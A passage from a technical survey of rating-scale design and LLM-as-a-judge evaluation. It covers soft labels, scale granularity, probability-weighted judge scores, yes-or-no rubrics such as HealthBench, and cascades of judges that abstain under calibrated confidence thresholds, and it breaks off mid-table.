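People found the short scales quick but frustrating. For letting them express their feelings adequately, they gave the two-point scale 18 out of 100, the seven-point scale 69 and the 101-point scale 79. Preston and Colman recommended seven, nine or ten points in general, and five or even three for people under time pressure. Their study used opinions of a restaurant, so the exact number may not carry over to grading an AI's output. But Kiritchenko and Mohammad's nine-point scale was within the recommended range, so its number of points is unlikely to explain why it did worse than best-worst scaling.

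### Degree and doubt

A graded label records how strongly an item has some property, not how sure the rater is. A rater who gives a comment 50 out of 100 for toxicity may be certain that it is moderately toxic, or may have no idea how toxic it is.

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) collected people's answers and their confidence separately in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*. They took 30 items from each of nine AI benchmarks, on subjects such as irony and moral judgement, and had 117 people answer on a slider from 0 to 100 and then rate their own confidence. Many answers fell in the middle of the slider, often with high confidence, although the benchmarks allow only one correct option. On some irony items, answers clustered at both ends of the slider, again with high confidence.

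Pooling the answers into one soft label would hide this, just as it hid the difference between the divisive and the ambiguous comment. Ying and colleagues give the example of "The Dress", a photograph in which people see the dress in different colours, though hardly any of them doubt what they see. Combining ten raters' answers can give a degree that none of them stated, but if a later layer needs to know how sure each rater was, the form has to include a question about it.

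### People who pass

The simplest way to record doubt is to let raters pass. Survey researchers have argued for decades about whether people who choose "no opinion" would give useful answers if that option were removed. If they wouldn't, removing it should add random answers to the data and lower its quality.

Krosnick and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, tested the effect of offering a "no opinion" option in nine experiments across three household surveys. People with the least education were the most likely to choose it, and offering it did not improve the quality of the answers. Many of the people who chose it apparently had an opinion but avoided the effort of working it out, which survey researchers call satisficing.

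This finding persuaded many survey organisations to leave the option out. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, thought it might not hold for subjects people know little about. They expected forced answers on those subjects to be guesses, which pull the result towards an even split. For example, suppose 20% of people have no view on a tax and the rest favour it by 70% to 30%. If the people with no view guess, measured support falls from 70% to 66%.

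In an online survey, 4,810 American adults said whether they supported eight policies, and a randomly chosen group could answer "don't know". The option changed the estimated level of support on only some of the issues, generally by one to three percentage points, and mainly on low-profile issues and among less informed people. People who had the option but still gave an opinion were also more confident in it than people without the option.

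These were opinion surveys with no right answers, so they are only a rough guide to grading. They suggest that a rater who skips a borderline insult probably leans one way, and that the lean is worth recording. A rater without the relevant knowledge, such as a layperson checking a tax calculation, is more likely to be guessing. If both raters leave the item blank, the next layer receives no information to distinguish them. Asking for the likelier answer and a separate mark of doubt would keep the first rater's lean and flag the second rater's guess.

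### "Unsure" about one option

An "unsure" answer can be informative if the rater attaches it to a particular option. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) showed 480 people images of digits and had them answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. Some images came from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and a neural network had made the others by blending two digits. A person who answers "yes" to 7, "unsure" to 1 and "no" to the rest has ruled out eight digits, which a "no opinion" answer would not do.

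The researchers avoided a tick-all-that-apply list because survey research has found that people tend to tick the first plausible option and give less thought to the others. Teams that collect response sets could run into the same problem.

To make a soft label, the researchers counted "yes" as 1 and "unsure" as 0.5, rescaled each person's answers to add up to 1, and averaged the results across the image's annotators (a mean of about six per image). The person in the example would contribute 0.67 for "7" and 0.33 for "1". They then trained three small neural networks on the soft labels and, for comparison, on only the majority label from the same answers.

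This comparison separates the effect of soft labels from the effect of correcting wrong labels, which earlier work mixed together because its new annotations also corrected errors. The new majority label differed from the original for about 3% of the MNIST images and about 33% of the blended ones. On blended images that all annotators labelled alike, correcting the labels alone raised accuracy by 9 to 15 percentage points. Switching from majority to soft labels added 4 to 7 points across the blended set and 1 to 5 points on MNIST.

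The soft labels also brought the networks' predicted probabilities closer to the spread of human answers. On MNIST images that people disagreed about, the best network's KL divergence from the human labels fell from 1.66 to 0.67. That measure favours networks trained on soft labels, since it uses soft labels as the standard. The accuracy gains are stronger evidence because accuracy was measured against the majority label.

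It is less clear how much the "unsure" answers contributed. Counting them as 1 instead of 0.5 made little difference to the results. The experiment also didn't test soft labels built from a single pick per person, so we can't tell whether the benefit came from each person's doubt or from disagreement between people. Pavlovic and colleagues warn against assuming that results from digits and small networks will hold for language or medical images.

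### A forced choice that brought out rarer answers

Letting raters answer freely does not always reveal more of what they think. In *On Crowdsourcing Task Design for Discourse Relation Annotation*, Yung and Demberg (2024) studied how people interpret the unstated link between two pieces of text. In "She closed the window. It had started to rain", the link could be "because" or "after". In an earlier project, about ten workers per item typed their own linking word and, if it was ambiguous, picked a more precise one from a short list. Yung and Demberg had workers label the same roughly 6,500 items by choosing one of 28 linking words.

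Workers agreed less when they used the fixed list. The most popular label for an item got 40% of the votes on average, compared with 51% when workers typed freely, and the number of different labels per item rose from 4.3 to 6.3. Workers favoured common links such as "and" or "as a result" when typing freely, while seeing the list reminded them of rarer ones. When the researchers reduced each item to one label, half of the broader types of link never appeared in the free-typing data, but all appeared in the fixed-list data. All 60 workers who had done enough of both tasks to be compared used a wider range of labels with the list.

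Some of the extra variety may be error. The researchers screened new workers but, unlike the earlier project, did not remove poor performers during the work. But the two methods shared at least one label on 71% of items when the researchers counted every label with more than 20% of an item's votes, compared with 43% when they counted only the top label. Workers using the fixed list on German, French and Czech versions of the texts also agreed about as little as those working on the English versions. Low agreement is therefore weak evidence that a form is bad. A team that chose the form with higher agreement would have lost most of the rare labels.

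Each worker in this task still chose a single label, and the range of answers came from differences between workers. But adding workers can't correct a bias in the method used to collect the labels. *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (Pyatkin, Yung and colleagues, 2023) compared the free-typing method with one in which workers linked two sentences by writing a question and its answer. On about 1,200 items, the two methods shared at least one label 88% of the time but produced the same full set only 6% of the time. Free typing produced too many "result" labels, and the question method produced too many labels marking one sentence as giving details of another.

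Such biases also affect how useful soft labels are for training. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained a language model on free-typing data alone, replacing majority labels with soft labels raised accuracy on Wikipedia text from 65% to 70% but lowered it on news from 34% to 29%. They then combined both methods' votes on the 1,200 shared items and kept the rest of the free-typing data. With this mix, soft labels beat majority labels on Wikipedia, news and recorded talks, raising accuracy on news from 35% to 41%.

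Teams can also reserve a second form for items where the first is known to be unreliable. Pyatkin and colleagues simulated relabelling just the "result" items with the question method. The share of Wikipedia items with at least one label that matched the experts' rose from 85% to 91%.

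## LLM judges on coarse and fine scales

Preston and Colman's work on human raters favoured scales of about seven to ten points, but a language model may use numbers differently. Two studies from 2026 tested scales on LLM judges, and their results seem to conflict. One found that judges agreed best with people on a scale from 0 to 5, while the other found smaller errors on finer scales, such as whole numbers from 0 to 100.

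### Changing the range

The first study, *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), had 12 graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items were drawn equally from six benchmarks, on subjects such as toxicity, moral choices and the quality of summaries. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so an answer worth 74 out of 100 could also get 7.4 out of 10 or 3.7 out of 5. The study therefore changed the range of the scale without changing how finely raters could score.

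The researchers compared the average score from the 12 people with the average from the six models, using two measures. The normalised error is the mean gap between the two scores, as a share of the scale's range. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is roughly

variance between items / (variance between items + variance between raters + remaining variance)

Unlike an ordinary correlation, the intraclass correlation (ICC) falls when one rater scores everything higher than another. Suppose people score five answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge scores them 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The ordinary correlation is 1, but the ICC is 0.83 and the normalised error on a 0–5 scale is 0.20. If the people's scores instead run from 3 to 4 in quarter-point steps and the judge again scores each answer one point lower, the normalised error is still 0.20 but the ICC drops to 0.24, because a one-point gap is large compared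 with the differences between answers.

| Scale | ICC, people against models | Normalised error | ICC within the human panel | ICC within the model panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.111 | 0.957 | 0.944 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.122 | 0.941 | 0.950 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.115 | 0.953 | 0.947 |

The lead of 0–5 over 0–100 is too small to rely on. With 150 items, a rough 95% interval around 0.853 runs from 0.80 to 0.89, though scoring the same items on each scale makes the comparison somewhat more precise. The weak result for 0–10 may come partly from the human raters. The models agreed with each other slightly better on that scale than on the other two, but the six men on the human panel agreed with each other least (0.836, against about 0.90 on the others). Between 0–5 and 0–10, the models' agreement with the men's average fell from 0.839 to 0.751, while agreement with the women's average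 fell only from 0.831 to 0.805.

The best scale also differed between benchmarks. It was 0–100 for judging how similar two sentences are and 0–10 for rating chatbot answers.

A model's scores on one scale don't always convert well to another, which matters for anyone comparing published results. After Li and colleagues rescaled each model's scores to a common range, the ICC between its three sets averaged 0.95 for toxicity but only 0.74 for chatbot answers, where the smallest model, Mistral 7B, had an ICC of 0.48. The models ran at a setting that makes their output partly random, so some of this inconsistency would probably appear even if a model used the same scale twice.

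### Changing the fineness

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared coarse and fine scales. They combined ten models, three prompts and four scales into 120 judge designs, and had each design rate the sentiment of 501 sentences and the toxicity of 521. Two scales had seven whole-number levels, from 1 to 7 and from −3 to 3. The other two ran from 0 to 100 in whole numbers and from 0 to 1 with two decimal places. The researchers converted all the scores to a 1–7 range and compared them with the average of 10 people's ratings for sentiment and 15 for toxicity.

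Bias is how far a judge's average score lies above or below the human average. Error is the average gap per item between the judge's score and the human score, ignoring direction. Averaged over both tasks, bias was 0.08 points on the two finer scales and 0.15 on the seven-level scales. Error was 0.44 on the finer scales and 0.55 on the seven-level ones.

| Scale | Bias, both tasks | Error, sentiment | Error, toxicity |
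|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.54 |

Rounding could produce much of the difference in error. The human averages include fractions, and a judge that has to answer in whole numbers can't match an average of 2.4. Even a judge whose scores were exact before rounding would be off by about 0.25 points on average afterward. Rounding adds less error for an imperfect judge, because it sometimes moves a wrong score closer to the right one. If the judges' errors before rounding were the same as on the finer scales, about 0.33 for sentiment and 0.55 for toxicity, and followed a normal curve, a random rounding error of up to half a point would raise them to 0.40 and 0.60. The actual errors on the 1–7 scale were 0.41 and 0.61.

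This estimate is rough, especially for sentences near the ends of the scale, but it suggests that the judges' underlying ratings were much the same on the 1–7 scale as on the finer ones, and that rounding removed the fractions. Rounding accounts for about 0.06 of the 0.11-point gap in error, and most of the rest comes from the −3 to 3 scale.

The −3 to 3 scale has the same number of levels as 1 to 7, so fineness doesn't explain its extra errors. Judges using it rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think the zero causes this. A harmless sentence should get −3, but zero looks like the natural score for something neutral, and it converts to 4 out of 7, or "moderately toxic". Prompts that explained every level reduced the problem. Without the −3 to 3 scale, the difference in bias between coarse and fine scales shrinks to about 0.02 points, too little to matter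 for most purposes.

The two studies are therefore compatible. Li and colleagues let raters use fractions on every scale and averaged across six models, so rounding had little chance to affect the comparison. A team that wants to reproduce an average human rating should let its judge use decimals or a 0–100 scale, and start the scale at zero or one.

The team should also test candidate judges on the scale it plans to use. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked in the top three of ten models on the seven-level sentiment scales but eighth to tenth on the 0–100 scale. Across the 12 combinations of prompt and scale, five different models ranked first for sentiment and six for toxicity.

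### The average score or the most likely one

Even on a coarse scale, an LLM judge can provide more information than a whole number. Before the model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every score it could write. Most teams keep only the score it writes, which is usually the most likely one. They could instead average all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose a judge scores two answers from 1 to 9. It gives answer A a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and answer B a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. The answers tie if we compare their most likely scores, which are both 7, but A wins if we compare their averages, which are 7.4 and 6.6.

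Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared a judge's most likely score with its average score on pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. They used four models and several ways of asking, and gave half a point for a tie. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. On RewardBench, a standard set of such pairs, GPT-4o scoring answers one at a time was 84.0% accurate with the most likely score and 88.0% with the average. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was 72.2% accurate with the most likely score and 79.3% with the average.

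Ties explain nearly all of the gain. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and on those pairs the average score picked the better answer 72% of the time. A tie earns half a point, so going from 50% to 72% on 17% of the pairs adds 3.7 percentage points, close to the actual gain of 4. The same calculation for Llama gives 6.7 points, compared with an actual gain of 7.1.

A finer scale is no substitute for averaging over the judge's possible scores. When Wang and colleagues increased the scale from 9 levels to 99, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied slightly more often, on 20% of pairs, and its accuracy fell to 81.7%. A team that needs whole numbers can average first and then round to one of 99 levels. This cut ties to 3% of pairs and gave an accuracy of 86.5%.

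Whether averaging comes before or after choosing a winner matters even more when a judge compares two answers directly. Judges often favour whichever answer comes first, so teams ask twice with the order reversed. If the judge picks a different answer each time, its two verdicts cancel out. But if it was 90% sure the first time and 55% sure the second, averaging the probabilities before choosing a winner still gives a result. Averaging first raised Llama's accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1% when it could answer "better", "equal" or "worse".

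In the same kind of comparison, giving the judge more options made it less accurate. With averaged probabilities, Llama scored 74.2% when it had to pick the better answer, 73.2% when it could also rate them equal, and 70.0% with five options from "much better" to "much worse". The two-option form loses little information because the probability of the winning option already indicates how strong the preference is. A team can therefore ask the judge only which answer is better and still get a fine-grained result, provided it uses the probabilities and not just the verdict.

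That approach works less well if the judge reasons in writing first. Once it has written that an answer misses the main point, it puts nearly all its probability on a low score. With written reasoning, the spread of GPT-4o's scores shrank from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale's range. Llama's accuracy on RewardBench using the average score was 72.7% with reasoning and 79.3% without it.

All four models are old, and they gave at most a brief explanation before scoring. The ten models in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study reason at length before they answer, so their final probabilities may show little about how uncertain they were. A team could instead run such a judge several times and average the scores, a method that Wang and colleagues didn't test.

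### Equal accuracy, different leniency

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also tested yes-or-no verdicts. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects. Each judge received the question, the reference answer and Gemini's answer, and marked Gemini's answer correct or incorrect. The 60 judge designs combined ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. Their accuracy averaged 96.5% and ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%. Reducing the reasoning effort made no real difference.

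The direction of the errors varied far more. The researchers define leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepts a wrong answer rather than rejects a right one. Leniency was 81.3% with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest. Across models, it ranged from 41.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 97.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Leniency matters because verdicts are usually added into a total. With the shortest prompt, the judges made 406 errors in 12,000 verdicts, about 330 of them lenient and 76 strict, so they overstated the share of correct answers by 2.1 percentage points. With the longest prompt, they made more errors (475), but about 249 were lenient and 226 strict. These nearly cancelled out, so the overstatement was only 0.2 points.

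Two judges with identical accuracy can also produce quite different totals. Gemini 3.7 Flash with the shortest prompt and DeepSeek V4 Pro with the longest each made 76 errors in 1,200 verdicts. Nearly all of Gemini's errors were lenient, so its total overstated the share of correct answers by 6 points. DeepSeek's were mostly strict, so its total understated it by 2.7 points. A team that knows how often its judge errs in each direction can correct the total, but not the individual verdicts.

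Some of the longer prompt's effect may come from changing the question judges were asked. It told them to reject an answer if its reasoning contained a critical error, even if the final result looked plausible. An answer with the right result but a faulty derivation is therefore wrong under the long prompt, whereas the short prompt leaves it indeterminate. Gemini 3.7 Flash may also have been lenient because another Gemini model wrote the answers.

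The accuracy figures are probably somewhat too high. For 553 of the 600 items, the researchers took the verdict of at least 90% of the designs as the truth, so a mistake that nearly all the judges shared would count as correct. They settled the other 47 by hand, and those items produced 1,004 of the 1,267 errors. Yet a bare "correct" looks the same whether the item is one of those 47 or one on which every judge agreed.

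### Rubrics made of yes-or-no criteria

Many developers now get a fine-grained score by asking a judge a long list of yes-or-no questions and adding up the results. A prominent example is HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it tests models on 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries helped develop it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, counts 48,562 yes-or-no criteria in HealthBench.

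Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. An answer's score is its points divided by the most it could have earned. Suppose a rubric offers 8 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 7 for naming the likely cause and 5 for asking how long the symptoms have lasted, and takes away 6 for recommending a harmful drug. An answer that mentions the ambulance and the likely cause but also recommends the drug gets 8 + 7 − 6 = 9 points out of 20, or 45%. Each verdict is only yes or no, but four verdicts allow up to 16 combinations.

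The main argument for yes-or-no criteria is that people and LLM judges apply them more consistently. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of language models, reports that five levels were too fine for some criteria even for human experts, so it uses two. According to the survey of rubrics, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) replaced graded scales with precise yes-or-no criteria and found significantly better agreement between raters.

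Few studies directly compare coarse and fine scales on the same criteria, partly because most chatbot benchmarks use one type of scale throughout, as *Autorubric* (2026) points out. One exception is *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which presents 2,593 criteria for grading long research reports by AI systems and compares two-way verdicts with three-way verdicts that allow partial credit. It measures agreement between judges and people by macro F1, which scores how well the judge identifies each type of verdict and averages the results, with 1 as perfect. Macro F1 was about 0.72 to 0.76 for two-way verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 for three-way ones.

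Some of that drop comes from adding a third option, since guessing among equally common verdicts would score about 0.5 with two options and 0.33 with three. The two-way judges got about half the way from their baseline to perfect agreement, and the three-way judges about a third. But macro F1 treats "partly met" in place of "met" as a complete miss, although the answer loses only half the credit for that criterion. If an answer half meets a criterion, a two-way verdict is always off by half the credit. The comparison therefore favours two-way verdicts for deciding whether a criterion is met, but doesn't show which format gives the more accurate total score.

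### When the total is a fine score

Adding up yes-or-no verdicts produces a fine-grained score only if some of the answers being compared meet criteria that others fail. A criterion that every answer meets doesn't help distinguish them, as with the unanimous yes votes for "good" and "wonderful".

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested this by having OpenAI's o3 answer 500 HealthBench questions and another model insert one clinical error, such as a wrong dose, into a copy of each answer. Clinicians reviewed a sample, and in about 80% of their reviews they thought the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Yet the most common result was the same rubric score for both versions. The chance that the original scored higher, counting ties as half, was only 0.599.

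The rubrics had 11.45 criteria per question on average, enough for thousands of different totals, but often none of the criteria covered the fact altered by the error. Question-specific criteria did better than general ones (0.61 against 0.54), and adding irrelevant criteria didn't help. Results on HealthBench Professional, a related test with about two criteria per question, were close to chance.

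Criteria that cover the important facts are easier to write when an official answer exists. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that when judges graded exam answers with a points rubric, the choice of judge accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores. Without the rubric, scores rose and differed more between judges.

The total also depends on whether the judge's errors on different criteria cancel out. These errors are common. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that three inexpensive LLM judges matched physicians' majority verdicts on 70% to 80% of HealthBench criteria. Some mismatches reflect doubt among the physicians, and the majority verdict often rests on few graders. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) notes that 94% of the cases had only two physician graders, so most disagreements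 were one against one.

Suppose an answer meets every criterion in a rubric, but the judge has a 20% chance of wrongly marking each one "not met". The score will average 80 out of 100. The table shows the score's standard deviation, which is how far it typically differs from that average.

| Criteria | Independent errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 | 27 |
| 20 | 9 | 23 |
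| 100 | 4 | 22 |

Going from 5 criteria to 100 turns a crude score into a precise one if the judge's errors on different criteria are independent, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, most of the noise remains however long the rubric is. Errors become correlated when one feature of an answer affects many verdicts. For instance, a judge that is biased against a blunt tone might mark a blunt answer down on accuracy, completeness and safety.

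HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, grades each criterion in a separate request, so one verdict can't influence the next, but a tendency the model has in every request will still affect all the verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch also used separate requests in their main tests, and all three of their LLM judges rarely gave high marks to a set of essays by language learners. People put 36% of the essay ratings in the top two of five levels, while no LLM judge put more than about 4% there. If a judge is equally harsh to every answer, the totals are too low but the ranking stays the same. If it is harsher to some writing styles than others, the ranking changes too, and adding more criteria of the same kind won't fix it.

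Checking a judge one criterion at a time can miss this problem. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written medical answers, repeated HealthBench's own check of its grader against 60,896 physician grades. It found a macro F1 of 0.707, almost the same as the 0.709 Arora and colleagues reported. This is good evidence that the grader's agreement with physicians is reproducible, but a judge could get the same result whether its errors were independent or correlated. A team that relies on totals needs to compare them with totals from human graders.

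Requiring a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion can also distort the total. Suppose there are ten criteria, and a well-calibrated judge thinks an answer has a 60% chance of meeting each one. The judge would say yes ten times and give the answer full marks, although the answer probably meets about six. Adding the probabilities gives 6. The probabilities would also distinguish this answer from one that the judge is sure meets all ten, which would get the same verdicts.

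Some judges can supply such probabilities. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. On HealthBench and a set of chemistry answers, its calibration error was between 0.056 and 0.096, and its probabilities separated met from unmet criteria with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.86. Summing these probabilities would still not remove errors that Jev makes on many criteria at once.

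## A cascade of judges that pass on what they are unsure of

Chow's rule needs calibrated probabilities, and LLM judges tend to be overconfident. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung and colleagues instead use a sample of human labels to set the confidence threshold. A cheap judge gives a verdict if it is confident enough and otherwise passes the item to a stronger judge. If the strongest judge is also unsure, the item gets no verdict. A team using the method chooses a target, such as 90% agreement with people, and the method guarantees with high probability that the accepted verdicts will meet it.

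The judges in the study, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, are from 2023 and 2024, so its figures for how many items a judge can handle are out of date. Researchers have since rerun the method with newer models, and some report that the guarantee failed.

### Testing thresholds from strict to loose

Each item is a pair of summaries or chatbot answers, and the judge has to pick the one that most human annotators preferred. The team sets two limits in advance. The first, α, is the highest rate at which the judge's verdicts may disagree with the human majority, such as 10%. The second, δ, is the highest acceptable chance that the chosen threshold breaks the first limit. Jung and colleagues set δ at 10%.

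The team also needs a calibration set, which is a sample of items that people have labelled. The main tests used 500. For any threshold, the team counts how many calibration items the judge is confident enough to accept, and on how many of those it disagrees with people. The observed rate could be low by luck, so the method replaces it with an upper limit from the binomial distribution. For k disagreements among n accepted items:

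upper limit = the highest rate R at which the chance of k or fewer disagreements in n items is at least δ

Suppose the judge accepts 100 items and disagrees with people on 3 of them. If its true disagreement rate were 6.6%, it would have about a 10% chance of 3 or fewer disagreements, and at any higher rate the chance would be smaller. The upper limit at δ = 0.1 is therefore about 6.6%, more than twice the observed 3%. With 30 disagreements in 1,000 items, the observed rate would still be 3%, but the limit would be 3.8%.

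Strict targets require many labels. Even a judge that never disagrees with people must accept at least 22 calibration items before the upper limit on its disagreement rate drops below 10%, and at least 230 before it drops below 1%.

A team that tried many thresholds and kept the loosest one that passed could easily pick one that had passed by luck. One remedy is to divide δ among the thresholds, but this makes every test harder to pass. Jung and colleagues instead test the thresholds in a fixed order, from strictest to loosest, and stop at the first one that fails. They don't have to divide δ because they can only select a bad threshold if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ.

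The table shows an invented search with 500 calibration items and a limit of 10%.

| Confidence threshold | Items accepted | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 3 | 3.0% | 6.6% |
| 0.90 | 180 | 9 | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| 0.85 | 250 | 18 | 7.2% | 9.8% |
| 0.80 | 300 | 26 | 8.7% | 11.1% |

The search fails at a threshold of 0.80, so the team uses 0.85 and gets verdicts on half the items. If the team had relied on the observed rate, it would also have accepted 0.80 and might have gone lower.

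### From the cheap judge to the strong one

To build a cascade, the team calibrates the cheapest judge first and removes the items it accepts from the calibration set. It calibrates the second judge on what is left, and then the third in the same way. Each later judge is therefore tested on the items that earlier judges found difficult. If two judges tend to make the same errors, the team counts those errors against the second judge when setting its threshold.

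Each of the three judges gets a third of δ, so the chance that any of their thresholds is bad is still at most 10%. The cascade's disagreement rate is a weighted average of the three judges' rates, so it can't be higher than the highest of them.

Sharing δ makes each test stricter. In the example above, the upper limit at a threshold of 0.85 would rise from 9.8% to 10.9% and fail the test. The first judge would have to use a threshold of 0.90 and accept 180 items instead of 250, although later judges may accept some of the other 70.

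An unsure judge passes on the item but not its own estimate. If Mistral-7B gives an 80% probability that the first summary is better, GPT-3.5-turbo still compares the two summaries from scratch. The cascade saves money by calling strong judges less often, but it discards the earlier estimate, which a later layer could have combined with its own.

### Three confidence signals

The method works with any confidence signal, but few items will be above the threshold if the signal separates right from wrong verdicts poorly. Jung and colleagues tested the judge's verdict probability, its stated confidence, and a signal of their own called simulated annotators.

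The judge simulates an annotator by reading five of one person's past choices in its prompt and predicting that person's next choice. It does this for five people, and the probabilities are averaged. The option with the higher average becomes the verdict, and that average is the confidence. When the simulated people disagree, confidence drops towards 50%.

| Judge | Signal | Calibration error, summaries | AUROC, summaries | Calibration error, chat | AUROC, chat |
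|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | Verdict probability | 0.196 | 0.731 | 0.217 | 0.642 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Stated confidence | 0.194 | 0.548 | 0.215 | 0.550 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Simulated annotators | 0.039 | 0.755 | 0.095 | 0.723 |
| Mistral-7B | Verdict probability | 0.306 | 0.613 | 0.374 | 0.457 |
| Mistral-7B | Stated confidence | 0.335 | 0.578 | 0.414 | 0.490 |
| Mistral-7B | Simulated annotators | 0.103 | 0.654 | 0.075 | 0.632 |

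Simulated annotators did best in every column. Calibration improved much more than discrimination, at least for GPT-4-turbo on summaries, where AUROC rose only from 0.731 to 0.755. Discrimination matters more here because the calibration set already corrects for overconfidence. Simulated annotators helped Mistral-7B more on chat, where its verdict probability had been slightly worse than chance at identifying its correct answers.

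Much of the benefit doesn't depend on imitating real people. When the examples had random labels, GPT-4-turbo's calibration error on summaries still fell from 0.196 to 0.079, about three quarters of the full improvement. The real labels mattered more for discrimination on summaries, where random ones raised AUROC only to 0.734.

This comparison left out items that people had rated as ties. A judge should be least sure about those items, so the figures don't show whether any of the three signals would detect a close call.

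### How often the cascade met its target

Jung and colleagues randomly split each dataset into calibration and test items 1,000 times and counted how often the accepted test verdicts met the target. The target was 90% agreement for summaries and 85% for chatbot answers.

| Method | Coverage, summaries | Runs on target, summaries | Coverage, chat | Runs on target, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo judges everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
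| GPT-4-turbo, stops at the target confidence | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4-turbo, threshold from the observed rate | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Cascade, threshold from the upper limit | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The cascade's success rates are close to the 90% implied by δ. Setting a threshold from the observed rate gave almost the same coverage but missed the target in about half the runs. This is expected, because a threshold that only just meets the target on one sample will often miss it on another.

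The cheaper judges supplied more than half of the accepted verdicts on summaries and over 80% of those on chat, but simulating five annotators takes five calls per item, which reduces the saving. On chat, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much with five annotators as asking GPT-4-turbo once about every item, and 0.66 times as much with one. Using one annotator instead of five lowered coverage only from 63.2% to 60.9%, so a team on a budget would lose little by doing so.

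The researchers also tried Auto-J, a dataset in which people could call a tie. GPT-4-turbo matched the human label on only 63.2% of its items. The cascade met an 80% target in 90.2% of runs, but it gave a verdict on only 42.6% of items.

### Asking in both orders

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) averages a judge's probabilities over both orders of a pair of answers, then uses the average both to pick the winner and to measure the judge's confidence. A judge that strongly prefers whichever answer comes first will therefore probably abstain.

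The method uses two calls per item instead of five, and it separated right from wrong verdicts better than simulated annotators did. With Qwen2.5-14B as the judge, its AUROC was 0.744 against 0.608 on Chatbot Arena, which collects real users' comparisons, and 0.777 against 0.600 on a set of multi-turn conversations. The comparison was somewhat unfair to simulated annotators, because the researchers measured confidence by the share of five simulated people who voted with the majority, which can only be 60%, 80% or 100%. Jung and colleagues had averaged probabilities instead.

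SCOPE also sets its threshold differently. It belongs to a family called conformal methods, which use a labelled sample to set a cut-off that also holds for new items, provided that the two are exchangeable, meaning that new and old items could have come in any order. With a 10% error limit, SCOPE accepts the loosest threshold at which

errors ≤ 0.1 × items accepted − 1

If the judge accepts 100 calibration items, SCOPE therefore allows nine errors. The binomial upper limit, with δ at 10%, allows five. SCOPE allows more because its guarantee is weaker. It keeps the error rate within 10% on average over many calibration samples, but doesn't limit how often a single sample produces a threshold that does worse. Across the tests with a 10% limit, the average error was between 9.7% and 9.9%, so many individual runs probably exceeded the limit. A team usually has only one calibration set, so it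 may prefer the stricter binomial rule.

Coverage at the 10% limit depended heavily on the judge and the data. It ranged from 43.0% with Qwen2.5-7B to 58.3% with Llama 3.1 70B on Chatbot Arena, and from 59.4% to 98.3% on RewardBench. The researchers report that their method accepted up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as a threshold set from the observed error rate. But that threshold was applied to the ordinary verdict probability from a single order, so the gain reflects a better confidence signal as well as a different rule.

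With a stricter limit of 5%, Qwen2.5-7B gave verdicts on only 1.8% of the multi-turn conversations and Llama 3.1 70B on only 7.2%. These tests also left out ties, and the method needs access to the judge's probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

### Confidence that doesn't rise with agreement

In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026), Jin, Tao and colleagues reran the cascade with newer open models. They found that agreement with people sometimes fell as the judge's confidence rose, so they trained a small neural network to produce a confidence score that rises more consistently with agreement. The table shows the percentage of runs that met an 85% agreement target. Both cascades end with GPT-OSS-120B.

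| First two judges | Signal | Instructions (AlpacaEval) | Helpfulness and harm (HH-RLHF) | Chatbot Arena | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
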